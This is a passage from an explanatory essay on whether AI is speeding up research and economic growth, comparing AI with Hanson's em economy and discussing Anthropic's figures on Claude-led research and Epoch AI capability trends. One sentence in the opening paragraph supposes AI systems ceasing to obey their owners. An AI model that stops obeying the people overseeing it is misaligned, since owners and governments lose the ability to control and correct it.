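With AI, humans have one advantage that they would lack in the em economy. AI systems today own nothing, and the income from their work goes to the people and companies that own them. As long as that lasts, a government can tax those owners or change the rules without the AI's consent. Most people would still depend on how a small number of owners and officials used their power. People would also lose this protection if the systems stopped obeying their owners. The 2026 Medicare breach made that possibility easier to take seriously.

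### Whether AI is speeding anything up yet

AI companies are already using AI for much of their own research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and the figure doesn't measure how much faster the work goes.

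Evidence about the pace of AI progress is mixed. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capabilities index, and its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. The shorter doubling time for task length also fits a speed-up around then. But both changes began well before AI led much research, and more spending on computers or better training methods could explain them. A later Epoch AI update, with data to September 2026, puts the rise since September 2024 at 14 points a year, so the index shows no further acceleration during the months when Claude's share of the work grew quickly.

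World output still grows by about 3% a year, so the wider economy shows no sign of a new growth mode. This doesn't rule out a later acceleration, because the first effects would be too small to see, as they are in Hanson's growth formula, where growth speeds up gradually.
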